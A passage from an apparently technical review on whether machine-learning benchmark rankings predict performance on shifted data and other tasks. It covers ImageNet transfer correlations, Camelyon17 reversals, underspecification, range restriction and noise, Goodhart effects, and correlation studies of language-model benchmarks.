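An R² of 0.996 means that r is about 0.998. Under the normal assumption used earlier, a model leading by 0.2 standard deviations would keep its lead 99% of the time, compared with 61% when r is 0.9. At the other end of the range, where R² is 0.536, about one in four pairs of models would be in the wrong order.

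The high R² values partly reflect the wide range of the models' scores. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods of predicting accuracy on shifted data, prefers rank correlation to R² because a few outlying models can produce a high R² even when the ranks agree poorly.

Among Fang and colleagues' better networks, ImageNet accuracy correlated at only 0.17 with accuracy on camera-trap pictures. For the models that Miller and colleagues first trained on ImageNet, accuracy at familiar cameras correlated at about 0.94 with accuracy at new ones. The two studies tested different sets of models, but the obvious explanation is that a test on camera-trap pictures predicts accuracy at other camera traps much better than ImageNet does.

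Older theory does not explain why the lines are so straight. It limits how far a model's accuracy can move when the data change by a given distance, but allows any ranking of the models within that limit. Miller and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the data form two clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each class. The shift rescales the clouds and moves their centres in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction any given classifier uses to separate the clouds, so the move gives no classifier an advantage over another. Departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d.

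This argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to the differences between the models. Someone who knew the models could choose a direction for the shift that hurt some much more than others. The size of a shift is therefore not enough to predict whether a ranking will hold.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. When they added independent random noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 pictures, R² was only 0.44. Neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs tend to vary together, and R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation. Their theory predicts this difference, but it does not explain why fog weakens the correlation so little.

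The most serious exception is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model must detect breast cancer. The shifted test images come from a hospital that supplied no training images and uses different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread.

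### When higher scores go with worse results

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17 and found that better performance on data from the training distribution can go with worse performance on data from outside it. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random starts. They retrained only the last layer of each network, ten times, and saved a model after each of the ten passes through the data in every run, which gave 1,000 models.

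For nearly all of the ten networks, the models with slightly higher accuracy on the original hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The range on the original hospitals was narrow, so the researchers also trained 24,000 models with a method that pushes them to rely on different features. The downward trend was then much clearer, but there was also an upward trend. This suggests that training improves both accuracies up to a point, after which further gains on the original hospitals reduce accuracy at the new one.

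Earlier studies could easily have missed this downward trend. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models from the tenth pass and put all ten networks on one plot. The plot showed a vertical band of models with almost equal original scores and very different scores at the new hospital.

However, a leaderboard normally ranks finished models, so a reversal between stages of training matters more to a developer deciding when to stop training than to a buyer. The vertical band is more relevant to the buyer, and it is a serious problem on its own.

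Teney and colleagues found inverse relations between the two accuracies, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets. The trade-off was clear when models sorted scientific abstracts from a later period by subject. It was slight for yearbook portraits, where the two accuracies mostly rose together and diverged only among the highest scores, though that is the range in which leading models score. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how common such reversals are.

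The ranking of two models can reverse when one relies on a spurious feature, a pattern that helps on the original data and misleads on the new data. For example, suppose one model identifies birds only by the background, which matches the right label in 95% of the original pictures. Another uses only the bird's shape and gets 90% right on both the original and new data. The first model leads on the original data. It still leads on the new data if the background matches 92% of the time, but it falls behind if the background matches only 80%.

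Teney and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression. Adding a spurious feature reduces error on the original data and, if the feature's behaviour changes enough, increases error on the new data. They suggest that larger shifts make more features spurious. As shifts grow, a positive correlation between performance on the original and new data should first disappear or turn negative, and then every model should fail. They describe this ordering as informal.

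Errors in the training labels can also reverse the relation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports an experiment with handwritten digits whose colour partly gives away the answer. The shifted test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and digit. When some training labels were wrong and the models trained until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, models with higher accuracy on the original test had lower accuracy on the shifted test. With clean labels, or when training stopped early, the usual upward line returned. The paper also shows the reversal on satellite images from the collection for which Miller and colleagues reported an R² of 0.984. Whether the line holds therefore depends on the quality of the training data and the length of training, as well as on the two tests.

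### Equal scores, different behaviour

A benchmark can also fail to predict behaviour because the models tie on it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 identical copies of BERT, a language model from Google, on the same data, varying only the initial values of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, the standard test for this task. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a diagnostic set built to expose shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This shortcut fails when the subject and object are swapped, since "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor."

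The table gives results on sentences where that shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Guessing would score 50%, and a model that always used the shortcut would score zero.

| Type of sentence | Lowest of 100 models | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
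| In the passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The MNLI ranking of these models would be close to meaningless. On average, two of the models gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 MNLI examples. If two equally good models disagreed on the rest, chance alone would typically separate their scores by up to about a quarter of a point, and the scores of all the models span only 1.2 points.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured this kind of luck directly by fine-tuning the smaller BERT model 1,000 times on another language task. The runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on a second set from the same source. But luck cannot account for a spread from 0% to 66%.

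McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit the data equally well, and that which one a model reaches depends on small accidents. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this, in which the models that used sentence structure and those that relied on the shortcut occupied separate basins (regions of low training error with higher error between them).

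D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) name the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. When those models behave differently elsewhere, their held-out scores are no help in choosing between them.

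One example from D'Amour and colleagues is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β - 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early growth of 0.2 a day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 days and β = 1.2 with D = 1 day equally well. In the standard epidemic model they use, about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. More early data of the same kind would not help much to distinguish the two cases, because their forecasts differ only later in the epidemic.

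Here a model that behaves well on the new data can score just as high on the original data, but training may not produce it. In Teney and colleagues' inverse relations, by contrast, the highest original score requires a feature that later misleads. The two problems also look different across training runs. If the data favour a bad solution, every run should show the same defect, as nearly all of McCoy and colleagues' models did on passive sentences. If the data don't favour one solution over another, the runs differ, as they did on swapped subjects and objects.

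D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in image recognition. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network with much more pretraining, 30 times. They tested the models on ImageNet, distorted ImageNet pictures, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

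| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied about 24 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which runs would do best on distorted pictures, and neither did accuracy on a different type of distortion. The rank correlation between ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (not statistically significant) and 0.47 for BiT (statistically significant).

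These results are compatible with Miller and colleagues' straight lines. BiT beats ResNet-50 on every test in the table by far more than the variation between runs, so the ranking of the two networks is reliable, although the ranking of 50 copies whose ImageNet scores differ by a fraction of a point is not. Underspecification is therefore a modest problem on the distorted pictures for someone choosing between the two networks. It is a severe problem on the HANS sentences, where copies of the same model ranged from total failure to better than chance.

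D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem outside neural networks. They built 1,000 formulas for predicting eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The formulas did about equally well on British participants in a health study. Their ranking on those participants had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on participants the researchers classed as non-British. At that correlation, about 55% of pairs of formulas would be in the same order in both rankings.

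### Behaviours that a benchmark never exercises

If no question on a benchmark depends on a certain behaviour, two models can behave in opposite ways and still get the same score. Choosing the model with the higher score therefore doesn't directly select for the behaviour. The score may still help predict the behaviour if something else connects the two, such as general capability or a developer's habit of training for both. Whether such a connection exists has to be tested, and a high score is no evidence of it.

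Suppose the hospital's two leading candidates both score 88% on the security questions, and no question lets a model pass a doubtful case to a human. In use, one candidate may hand over every doubtful alert while the other always guesses. A longer test with similar questions would measure their accuracy more precisely but would not reveal this difference.

How much models differ on such a behaviour depends on their training. McCoy and colleagues' models all scored between 93% and 98% on sentences of the same kind where the shortcut gave the right answer, but their scores varied widely where it gave the wrong one. Most of the models were small by current standards and had learned a single narrow task. Today's language models have far broader training, some of it aimed at safety, which could make their behaviour more consistent or leave other gaps.

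D'Amour and colleagues conclude that developers need to test explicitly for any required behaviour that a good score on the standard test does not guarantee. One such test may not be enough, because results on one distortion only weakly predicted results on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses partial correlations to check whether results on shifted tests still agree after controlling for the original score.

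The tests also have to cover the exact version of the model that people will use. McCoy and colleagues' 100 models shared a design, a starting point and a training set, but testing one would have revealed little about how another handled swapped subjects and objects. If the hospital's supplier retrains its model and reports the same benchmark score, the hospital still needs to recheck whether the model hands over doubtful alerts.

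## Statistical reasons why a ranking stops predicting

A benchmark ranking may fail to predict performance on a distant task because the task needs different skills. But the correlation between benchmark and task scores can also fall because of how a study chose its models or how precisely it measured them, and other choices can make the correlation too high. A simple statistical model helps to separate these causes.

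### One shared ability

Suppose every AI model has some amount of a general ability, g, that matters for all tests. Its score on a test is then

score = a × g + specific part + noise

The specific part is skill that helps only on this test, such as familiarity with its format. Noise is luck, such as which questions the test happens to include. The test's loading, a, measures how strongly the score depends on the shared ability, g. If the scores and g each have mean zero and standard deviation one, the loading is the correlation between them.

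On that scale, the correlation between two tests is the average, over all models, of one score times the other. Multiplying out the two scores gives a₁ × a₂ × g², plus terms that involve the specific parts and the noise. The average of g² is one. The other terms average zero, because the specific parts and the noise are unrelated to g and to each other. So

r = a₁ × a₂

The table keeps the source benchmark's loading at 0.9 and varies the target's. The last column uses the normal assumption from earlier.

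| Target's loading | Correlation with the source benchmark | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 53% |
| -0.5 | -0.45 | 35% |

In this model, a distant task is harder to predict only if its loading is closer to zero. A behaviour that gets worse as models improve has a negative loading, but it can be quite predictable. Suppose that more capable models are more confident and therefore pass fewer doubtful alerts to the hospital's staff. If the loading is −0.5, the hospital could reverse the leaderboard and get 65% of pairs in the right order, as many as with a loading of +0.5. At a loading of 0.1, the ranking is nearly useless in either direction.

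*AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts the one-ability model with a model in which every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. It describes the second model as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. If that assumption were true, benchmark scores would be uncorrelated, but actual scores are much closer to the one-ability model. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten common benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor, so the one-ability model predicts a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two of them. All ten benchmarks tested capability, so these loadings provide no evidence about safety behaviours.

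A single general ability may also not be enough to explain benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis in which Ilić and Gignac needed two factors, a general one and another for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. If two abilities are unrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings on the first ability plus the product of their loadings on the second. For example, if a source benchmark has loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 and a target has loadings of 0.5 and -0.6, their correlation is 0.40 - 0.30 = 0.10. The correlation is low because the two products nearly cancel, even though both benchmarks depend substantially on both abilities.

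### Comparing only similar models

Range restriction lowers a correlation without any change in the tests. The target score has a part that the source score predicts, with variance r², and a remainder with variance 1 - r². If the comparison includes only models with similar source scores, the first part varies less and the remainder varies as much as before. Let u be the standard deviation of source scores in the restricted panel divided by that in the full panel. The correlation in the restricted panel is then

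r' = ru / √(1 + r²(u² - 1))

When the standard deviation of source benchmark scores in a subset of models is 0.3 times that of the full panel (u = 0.3), a correlation of 0.80 in the full panel falls to 0.37 in the subset, and the share of pairs in the right order falls from 80% to 62%. The source benchmark still predicts each model's target score as accurately, but the differences between the models are smaller relative to the prediction errors.

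In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) found this effect in data from more than 50 benchmarks and 200 models. Benchmark rankings agreed less on models with neighbouring ranks than on the same number of models drawn at random, and the difference was largest for small sets of models. The researchers also report that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three models.

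### Noise, ceilings and averages

Noise lowers correlations too. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. The observed correlation equals the correlation without noise multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities.

The hospital's held-out suite has 300 alerts, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of three points, the suite's reliability is about 0.63. If the true correlation with a perfectly reliable leaderboard were 0.80, the observed correlation would be 0.63, or 0.75 with 1,200 alerts. Noise matters more when the models are similar, so it adds to the effect of range restriction.

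Noise matters more when models score close to a benchmark's maximum, because luck then largely decides their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) checked five benchmarks and found that each was least informative about the models at the top of its range. On one benchmark, accuracy correlated only 0.21 with estimated capability within a narrow band of models.

Sha and Zhao (2026) show in *BenchScope* how to check whether a ceiling caused a pattern in results, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. As coding agents improved, the tasks seemed to distinguish between them in fewer separate ways. This trend disappeared on the 70 tasks where the spread of results had barely changed, which suggests that the ceiling at least partly caused it.

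Averaging over several targets, by contrast, raises the correlation, as it did for the ImageNet collections. In the one-ability model, if the source benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and each target has a loading of 0.5, the correlation is 0.45 with a single target and 0.80 with the average of 12. As more targets are added, it approaches an upper limit of 0.9, the source's loading. A very high correlation with a broad average therefore shows mainly that the source benchmark measures the shared ability well.

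### What these effects explain about ImageNet

These effects can be checked against the ImageNet results, where correlations ranged from 0.99 for retrained networks to as low as 0.05 on practical datasets.

Range restriction cannot explain the difference between the two main studies, because Kornblith and colleagues found higher correlations than Fang and colleagues over a narrower range of ImageNet accuracy.

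Range restriction explains part of the fall within Fang and colleagues' study. The standard deviation of ImageNet accuracy is 8.1 points across all 19 networks and 3.9 points across the 14 better ones, so u is 0.48. The table compares the correlation that range restriction would produce with the one they reported. The first two columns of figures are calculated from their published scores.

| Dataset | r, all 19 networks | Expected r, 14 networks | Reported r, 14 networks |
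|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Eye scans | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Proteins under a microscope | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Skin lesions | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Diseased cassava leaves | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Satellite images | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

On average, the correlation falls from 0.78 to 0.18. Range restriction accounts for the fall to 0.52, a little under half of the total. With only 14 networks, each reported correlation is within sampling error of the value the formula predicts. All six are lower than predicted, but they come from the same networks, so they are not independent evidence. The formula also assumes a straight-line relation. If early gains on ImageNet helped on every task and later gains did not, the correlation among the better networks would fall further than the formula predicts, as it did here.

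Noise and score ceilings can help explain weak correlations on some datasets but not others. The satellite test has 5,400 images and the better networks score about 99%, which gives a standard error of about 0.13 points. The standard deviation of their scores is only 0.18 points, so chance could account for up to half of the variation. That would reduce the expected correlation from 0.48 to about 0.32. The camera-trap test has 15,215 images, and scores are well below the maximum. If the images are independent, chance in image selection accounts for only about 2% of the variation between the 14 networks, far too little to explain a correlation of 0.17, though chance in training may add more variation.

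Averaging raises Kornblith and colleagues' figures, and it also affects a result that seemed to favour practical tests. Camera-trap results had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the average of the other five practical datasets, compared with 0.58 with ImageNet. An average of five tests has less noise than a single test. If all the tests measured one ability equally well, averaging alone would raise 0.58 to about 0.71. For the eye scans, it would raise 0.30 to about 0.45, while the actual figure was 0.70. Averaging therefore explains somewhat more than a third of the advantage in both cases. The rest suggests that the practical tasks, as this team trained and tested them, share something that ImageNet does not measure.

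None of these effects explains why Kornblith and colleagues found a much lower correlation for fixed features with public checkpoints than with retrained networks. Both correlations are averages over the same 12 datasets, and the public checkpoints had the wider range of ImageNet accuracy, from 69.8% to 82.7%. In terms of the statistical model, some developers' training settings had raised the part of the score specific to ImageNet.

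### Choosing models by their score

Developers use benchmark scores to decide which models to release and how to train the next ones. Both uses change what a high score means.

Suppose that scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of five points across models. Shared ability contributes four points and everything else contributes three. (Variances add, and 16 + 9 = 25.) Someone picks a model that scores ten points above average. The expected contribution of shared ability to its lead is

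10 × 16/25 = 6.4 points

The other 3.6 points come from specific skill and luck. If a target task depends only on the shared ability, on the same scale, the model's expected lead there is 6.4 points. Even without cheating, selecting for a high score tends to select for favourable specific skill and good luck as well as ability. This is regressional Goodhart, one of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant identify behind Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.

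Training on the score can do more damage. Suppose the developer trains the model on questions like the benchmark's, and it gains five more points that help nowhere else, raising its lead to 15 points. A buyer who applies the old formula expects a lead of 9.6 points on the target, but the actual lead is still 6.4. If developers do this to different extents, the variance of the specific part rises across the leaderboard. An increase from 9 to 20 would reduce the benchmark's loading from 0.80 to 0.67, so it would predict every other task less well.

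A high score is still useful. In the example before any extra practice, the correlation between score and shared ability is 0.80 across all models, but only about 0.41 among those at least ten points above average, because selection has narrowed the range. Yet shared ability still puts these models an expected 7.6 points above average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves a general version of this result for normally distributed quantities. When the goal varies more than the error in measuring it, stricter selection drives the correlation towards zero while the expected value of the goal continues to rise. A buyer can therefore reasonably use scores to exclude weak models, but may learn little from the order of those that remain.

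Random error in a score (regressional Goodhart) can shrink a gain but cannot turn it into a loss. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) makes this point about its own results for models optimised for an imperfect automatic score. If random error were the only problem, a more trusted score would always have risen along with the imperfect one, but it did not. The reversals that Teney and colleagues found in cancer detection must also have another cause, such as spurious features.

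Selection seems to have distorted the ImageNet ranking little for new pictures of the same kind. Recht and colleagues found that models ranked in almost the same order on such pictures after nearly ten years of tuning. Their test does not measure whether the tuning helped on other tasks.

### Developers, sizes and release dates

The shared ability in these calculations is whatever makes scores rise and fall together. It can reflect release date or model size rather than a skill. Epoch AI contrasts tests that span many years with Fiction.liveBench, which covers only models released since December 2024, a short enough period for rankings to disagree.

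Differences between developers can also create a correlation. Suppose one company's three models score 80%, 82% and 84% on the security questions and correctly hand over 90%, 88% and 86% of doubtful alerts. Another company's models score 60%, 62% and 64% and correctly hand over 50%, 48% and 46%. Across all six models, the correlation is 0.97, but within each company it is -1. The company with the higher scores is better at handing over alerts, but a hospital that has already chosen its supplier would do worse by picking that supplier's highest-scoring model. This reversal between a whole group and its parts is called Simpson's paradox.

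Sha and Zhao found a possible real example on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. Across 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a rank correlation of about +0.5 with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. Among 188 better-known models, the correlation was -0.64.

They attribute the change of sign largely to the different mix of model sizes, but by their own figures size does not explain all of it. After controlling for size, the correlation is still -0.63 among the 188 models and +0.32 in the full set. Something else about the smaller group must matter, perhaps how its developers trained the models or which models had detailed scores available. No leaderboard can combine the two tests well for those 188 models. Sha and Zhao prove that a weighted average of two tests with correlation r cannot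 correlate above √((1 + r)/2) with both, and for these models the limit is 0.42.

Such common causes do not matter to a buyer who chooses from the same mix of developers, sizes and dates, but they can mislead someone who compares same-sized models from one developer, or who expects that training a model to score higher will also improve the target behaviour.

### Small panels

Many studies of safety behaviours cover only a few models because each test is expensive. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for Pearson's r with 7 and 18 models, assuming the data are roughly normal and the models are independent.

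| Observed r | Interval with 7 models | Interval with 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.75 to 0.75 | -0.47 to 0.47 |
| 0.5 | -0.41 to 0.91 | 0.04 to 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 to 0.97 | 0.53 to 0.92 |

With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true relationship anywhere from a moderate trade-off to a nearly perfect match. Testing 20 unrelated behaviours on seven models would produce, on average, about one correlation stronger than 0.75 in either direction by chance. At least one apparent trade-off across seven models did not hold up.

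Eighteen models are enough to distinguish a strong relation from none, but not a moderate one from a weak one. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar judgement about its panel of 15 models. With that many models, a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true value is near zero. To bring the standard error below about 0.1, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) kept only benchmarks that shared more than 100 models with each of the others.

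The measured agreement between benchmarks depends on which models are compared, as well as how many. When Perlitz and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets of models at random, the agreement had a standard deviation of nearly 0.25. They recommend drawing at least ten models at random from the full range. This makes the estimate more stable, but it describes models in general, so a buyer choosing among the leading models also needs the agreement calculated for those models alone.

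A large panel can contain less information than its size suggests. Sha and Zhao's data include more than 8,400 model evaluations, but these come from about 700 families of models. Versions of one model tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so adding ten more narrows the calculated interval much more than it reduces the real uncertainty.

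## Correlations among language-model capability tests

The image experiments that varied the kind of task trained every model on the target task before testing it. Researchers can test language models on many different tasks without this training, which is closer to how most people use them. Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 capability benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

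The drop in median correlation from 0.79 within categories to 0.68 across them is small. Under the normal assumption used earlier, a rho of 0.79 keeps 80% of model pairs in order and a rho of 0.68 keeps 75%. The details are less certain, because the analysis section of Epoch's page counts 15 benchmarks and swaps the two medians. However, Epoch also comments that correlations across categories are "nearly as high" as those within them, which fits only if the within-category median is the higher one.

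Epoch also compared each benchmark with its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines them. The median correlation was 0.90, which is high partly because every benchmark contributes to the index. Even so, the lowest was 0.46, so at least one benchmark ranked models quite differently from the overall score.

### Categories that hardly matter

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) found similar agreement in a larger panel of 61 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, tested on 24 benchmarks. Kendall's tau averaged 0.52, so on average two benchmarks ranked 76% of model pairs in the same order. Epoch's median correlation of 0.73 corresponds to about 77%, although Epoch used mostly different models and benchmarks.

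Zhang and colleagues sorted their benchmarks into six categories. For each category, the last column of the table shows the average of their published figures for its agreement with the other five.

| Category | Mean tau within the category | Mean tau with other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Question answering | 0.61 | 0.57 |
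| Physics, biology and chemistry | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Medicine | 0.62 | 0.59 |

When each category counts equally, tau averages 0.61 within categories and 0.56 across them. Nearly all of this difference comes from the language-understanding tests, in which models judge, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Without these tests, the average is 0.62 both within and across categories.

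The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, correlate at only 0.55, possibly because their formats differ. In GSM8K, a model writes out its answer to a word problem, while in MathQA it chooses from a list. MathQA correlates more strongly, at 0.78, with ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that sharing a format mattered more than sharing a subject.

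These studies therefore provide only weak evidence that rankings on one capability test predict rankings on another less well as the tests become less similar. Most of the tests are also fairly similar, since they consist of short questions with known answers.

### Common sense in another setting

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, chose targets that need the skill a benchmark claims to measure but use it in a different setting. They tested 23 open models from six families on four commonsense benchmarks:

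- WinoGrande asks what an ambiguous word refers to.
- HellaSwag asks how an everyday scene most plausibly continues.
- Social IQA asks about people's motives and reactions.
- Physical IQA asks how objects work.

The researchers then gave the same models eight other tests, on topics such as sarcasm, indirect requests and characters with mistaken beliefs. They scored every test by comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to the possible answers, so the results did not depend on how well the model wrote.

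The commonsense rankings transferred poorly. Averaged over the eight tasks, the rank correlation for accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark, which corresponds to 58% to 63% of model pairs in the right order. Models moved by an average of about six places out of 23, only modestly less than the 7.7 places expected from a random reshuffle.

The top of the list was no more stable. Gevers and Daelemans compared the top three models on a benchmark with the top three on a task, dividing the number of shared models by the number of distinct models across the two lists. Two lists with one model in common score 0.20. No benchmark averaged above 0.25, while chance alone would give about 0.08.

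Range restriction cannot easily explain these results, because the models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters and were released from 2022 to 2024. None of them is close to today's leading models, though, so the exact figures may not apply to a shortlist of current models.

#### Which tasks the benchmarks predicted

Gevers and Daelemans also tested whether the commonsense benchmarks add predictive information beyond model size and scores on three control tests: one of grammar, one of advanced science questions, and a selection of mathematics and logic questions. One version of their equation used only model size and the control scores, and others added the commonsense scores. They fitted the equation on five of the six model families and used it to predict the results of the sixth, repeating this for each family in turn.

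The table summarises the results. Where it mentions two measures, these are accuracy and macro-F1, which gives rare and common answers equal weight.

| Target task | Approximate number of examples | Correlation with the commonsense benchmarks | Prediction for an unseen family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters with false beliefs | 192 | Positive | Good on both measures |
| Physically plausible stories (TRIP) | 100 | Positive | Good on both measures |
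| What a sentence presupposes | 201 | None reliably positive | Modest on both measures |
| What a speaker implies | 121 | Negative on macro-F1 | Better than the average on macro-F1 only |
| Indirect requests | 64 | None reliably positive | Better than the average on macro-F1 only |
| Timing in conversations | 60 | None reliably positive | Better than the average on accuracy, the only measure used |
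| Types of sarcasm | 100 | Positive, mainly on accuracy | Worse than the average |
| Emotions in conversations (CEI) | 31 | None reliably positive | Worse than the average |

R² is one for a perfect forecast, zero for a forecast that gives every model the average score, and negative for anything worse. On false beliefs, size and the control tests alone gave an R² of -0.28 for accuracy, and adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. On TRIP, R² rose from 0.04 to 0.45. The benchmarks therefore contained useful information about these two tasks that the controls did not.

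In a second analysis, Gevers and Daelemans calculated partial correlations to remove the effects of size, family and the control tests. No link between a benchmark and a task remained statistically significant after they allowed for the number of links tested. This doesn't show that the links are absent, because removing so many effects from only 23 results leaves little chance of detecting a real link.

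Accuracy on sarcasm rose with benchmark scores across the panel, but the equation could not predict it for a new model family. The correlation may reflect which families were in the panel more than any lasting connection between sarcasm accuracy and benchmark performance.

Noise could explain some of the failed predictions. The emotion test has only 31 examples, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% has a standard error of nine percentage points. Such a test could hardly rank 23 models reliably, even if the benchmarks measured exactly the right skill. Noise is a weaker explanation for the presupposition task, which has the most examples but which the benchmarks still predict only modestly.

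Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that false beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because they work similarly to the benchmarks. In both, the model must pick the option consistent with a character's beliefs or with a sequence of physical events. Implied meanings and indirect requests depend more on context and on what the speaker wants.

Across all the categories, benchmarks correlated less with tasks in their own category than with tasks in other categories. Gevers and Daelemans had expected the opposite, for example that Social IQA would predict social tasks better than physical ones.

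#### Whether better questions help

Benchmark makers often respond to such problems by removing faulty questions or rewording those that models might answer using a shortcut. Gevers and Daelemans tested one revised version of each of the four benchmarks. Three of the revised versions left the ranking of models largely unchanged, and none reliably improved the predictions.

WinoWhat, which paraphrases the WinoGrande questions, was the exception to the stable rankings. WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, but WinoWhat had only 0.35. Rewording the questions changed which models did well but did not make the ranking a better guide to other tasks. A cleaner benchmark may measure its own subject more fairly, but it does not necessarily predict performance on other tasks any better.

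### Thirteen tasks on the same kind of material

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) tested 45 open vision-language models on 13 different tasks with similar material, images of document pages in five languages. The tasks included copying out the text, classifying the document, finding names, answering questions, summarising and translating.

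Gabburo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.66 between scores on different tasks. It fell to 0.09 when they removed the effect of general ability, which they estimated for each pair of tasks from a model's average score on the other tasks. Someone who already knows a model's overall average therefore learns little about how it will do on one task from its score on another.

The overall average is still useful for forecasting, since a correlation of 0.66 puts about 73% of pairs of models in the right order. But the remaining partial correlation of 0.09 is not good evidence of a further connection. Even if one shared ability explained all the agreement, a partial correlation of about 0.08 would remain, because an average of the 11 other tasks would measure that ability slightly imperfectly.

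The type of task did make a difference here. After removing general ability, the seven pairs of tasks from the same group correlated at 0.38 on average, compared with 0.07 for the 71 pairs from different groups. Gabburo and colleagues shuffled the groupings 20,000 times and found a gap this large in about 0.9% of shuffles. Epoch's data may contain a similar pattern that is hard to see in the ordinary correlations, because differences in general ability dominate them.

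An average score can conceal large differences in how well a specialised model does different tasks. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model built to transcribe documents, came second at copying out text, with a score of 81.8, but scored only 19.7 at finding names. Another transcription model, dots.ocr, scored 75.6 at copying but only 0.3 at finding names, because it answered every request in its own page-layout format instead of doing what the user asked.

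Qwen3.6 27B had the highest overall score but ranked 23rd of the 45 models in the published scores on summaries with a stated limit, such as a maximum of 50 words. Gemma4 E2B, a much smaller model, scored 90.5 on these summaries, compared with Qwen's 78.6, although it averaged only 50.6 overall, compared with Qwen's 69.0. A company that needs such summaries would choose badly if it relied on the overall score.

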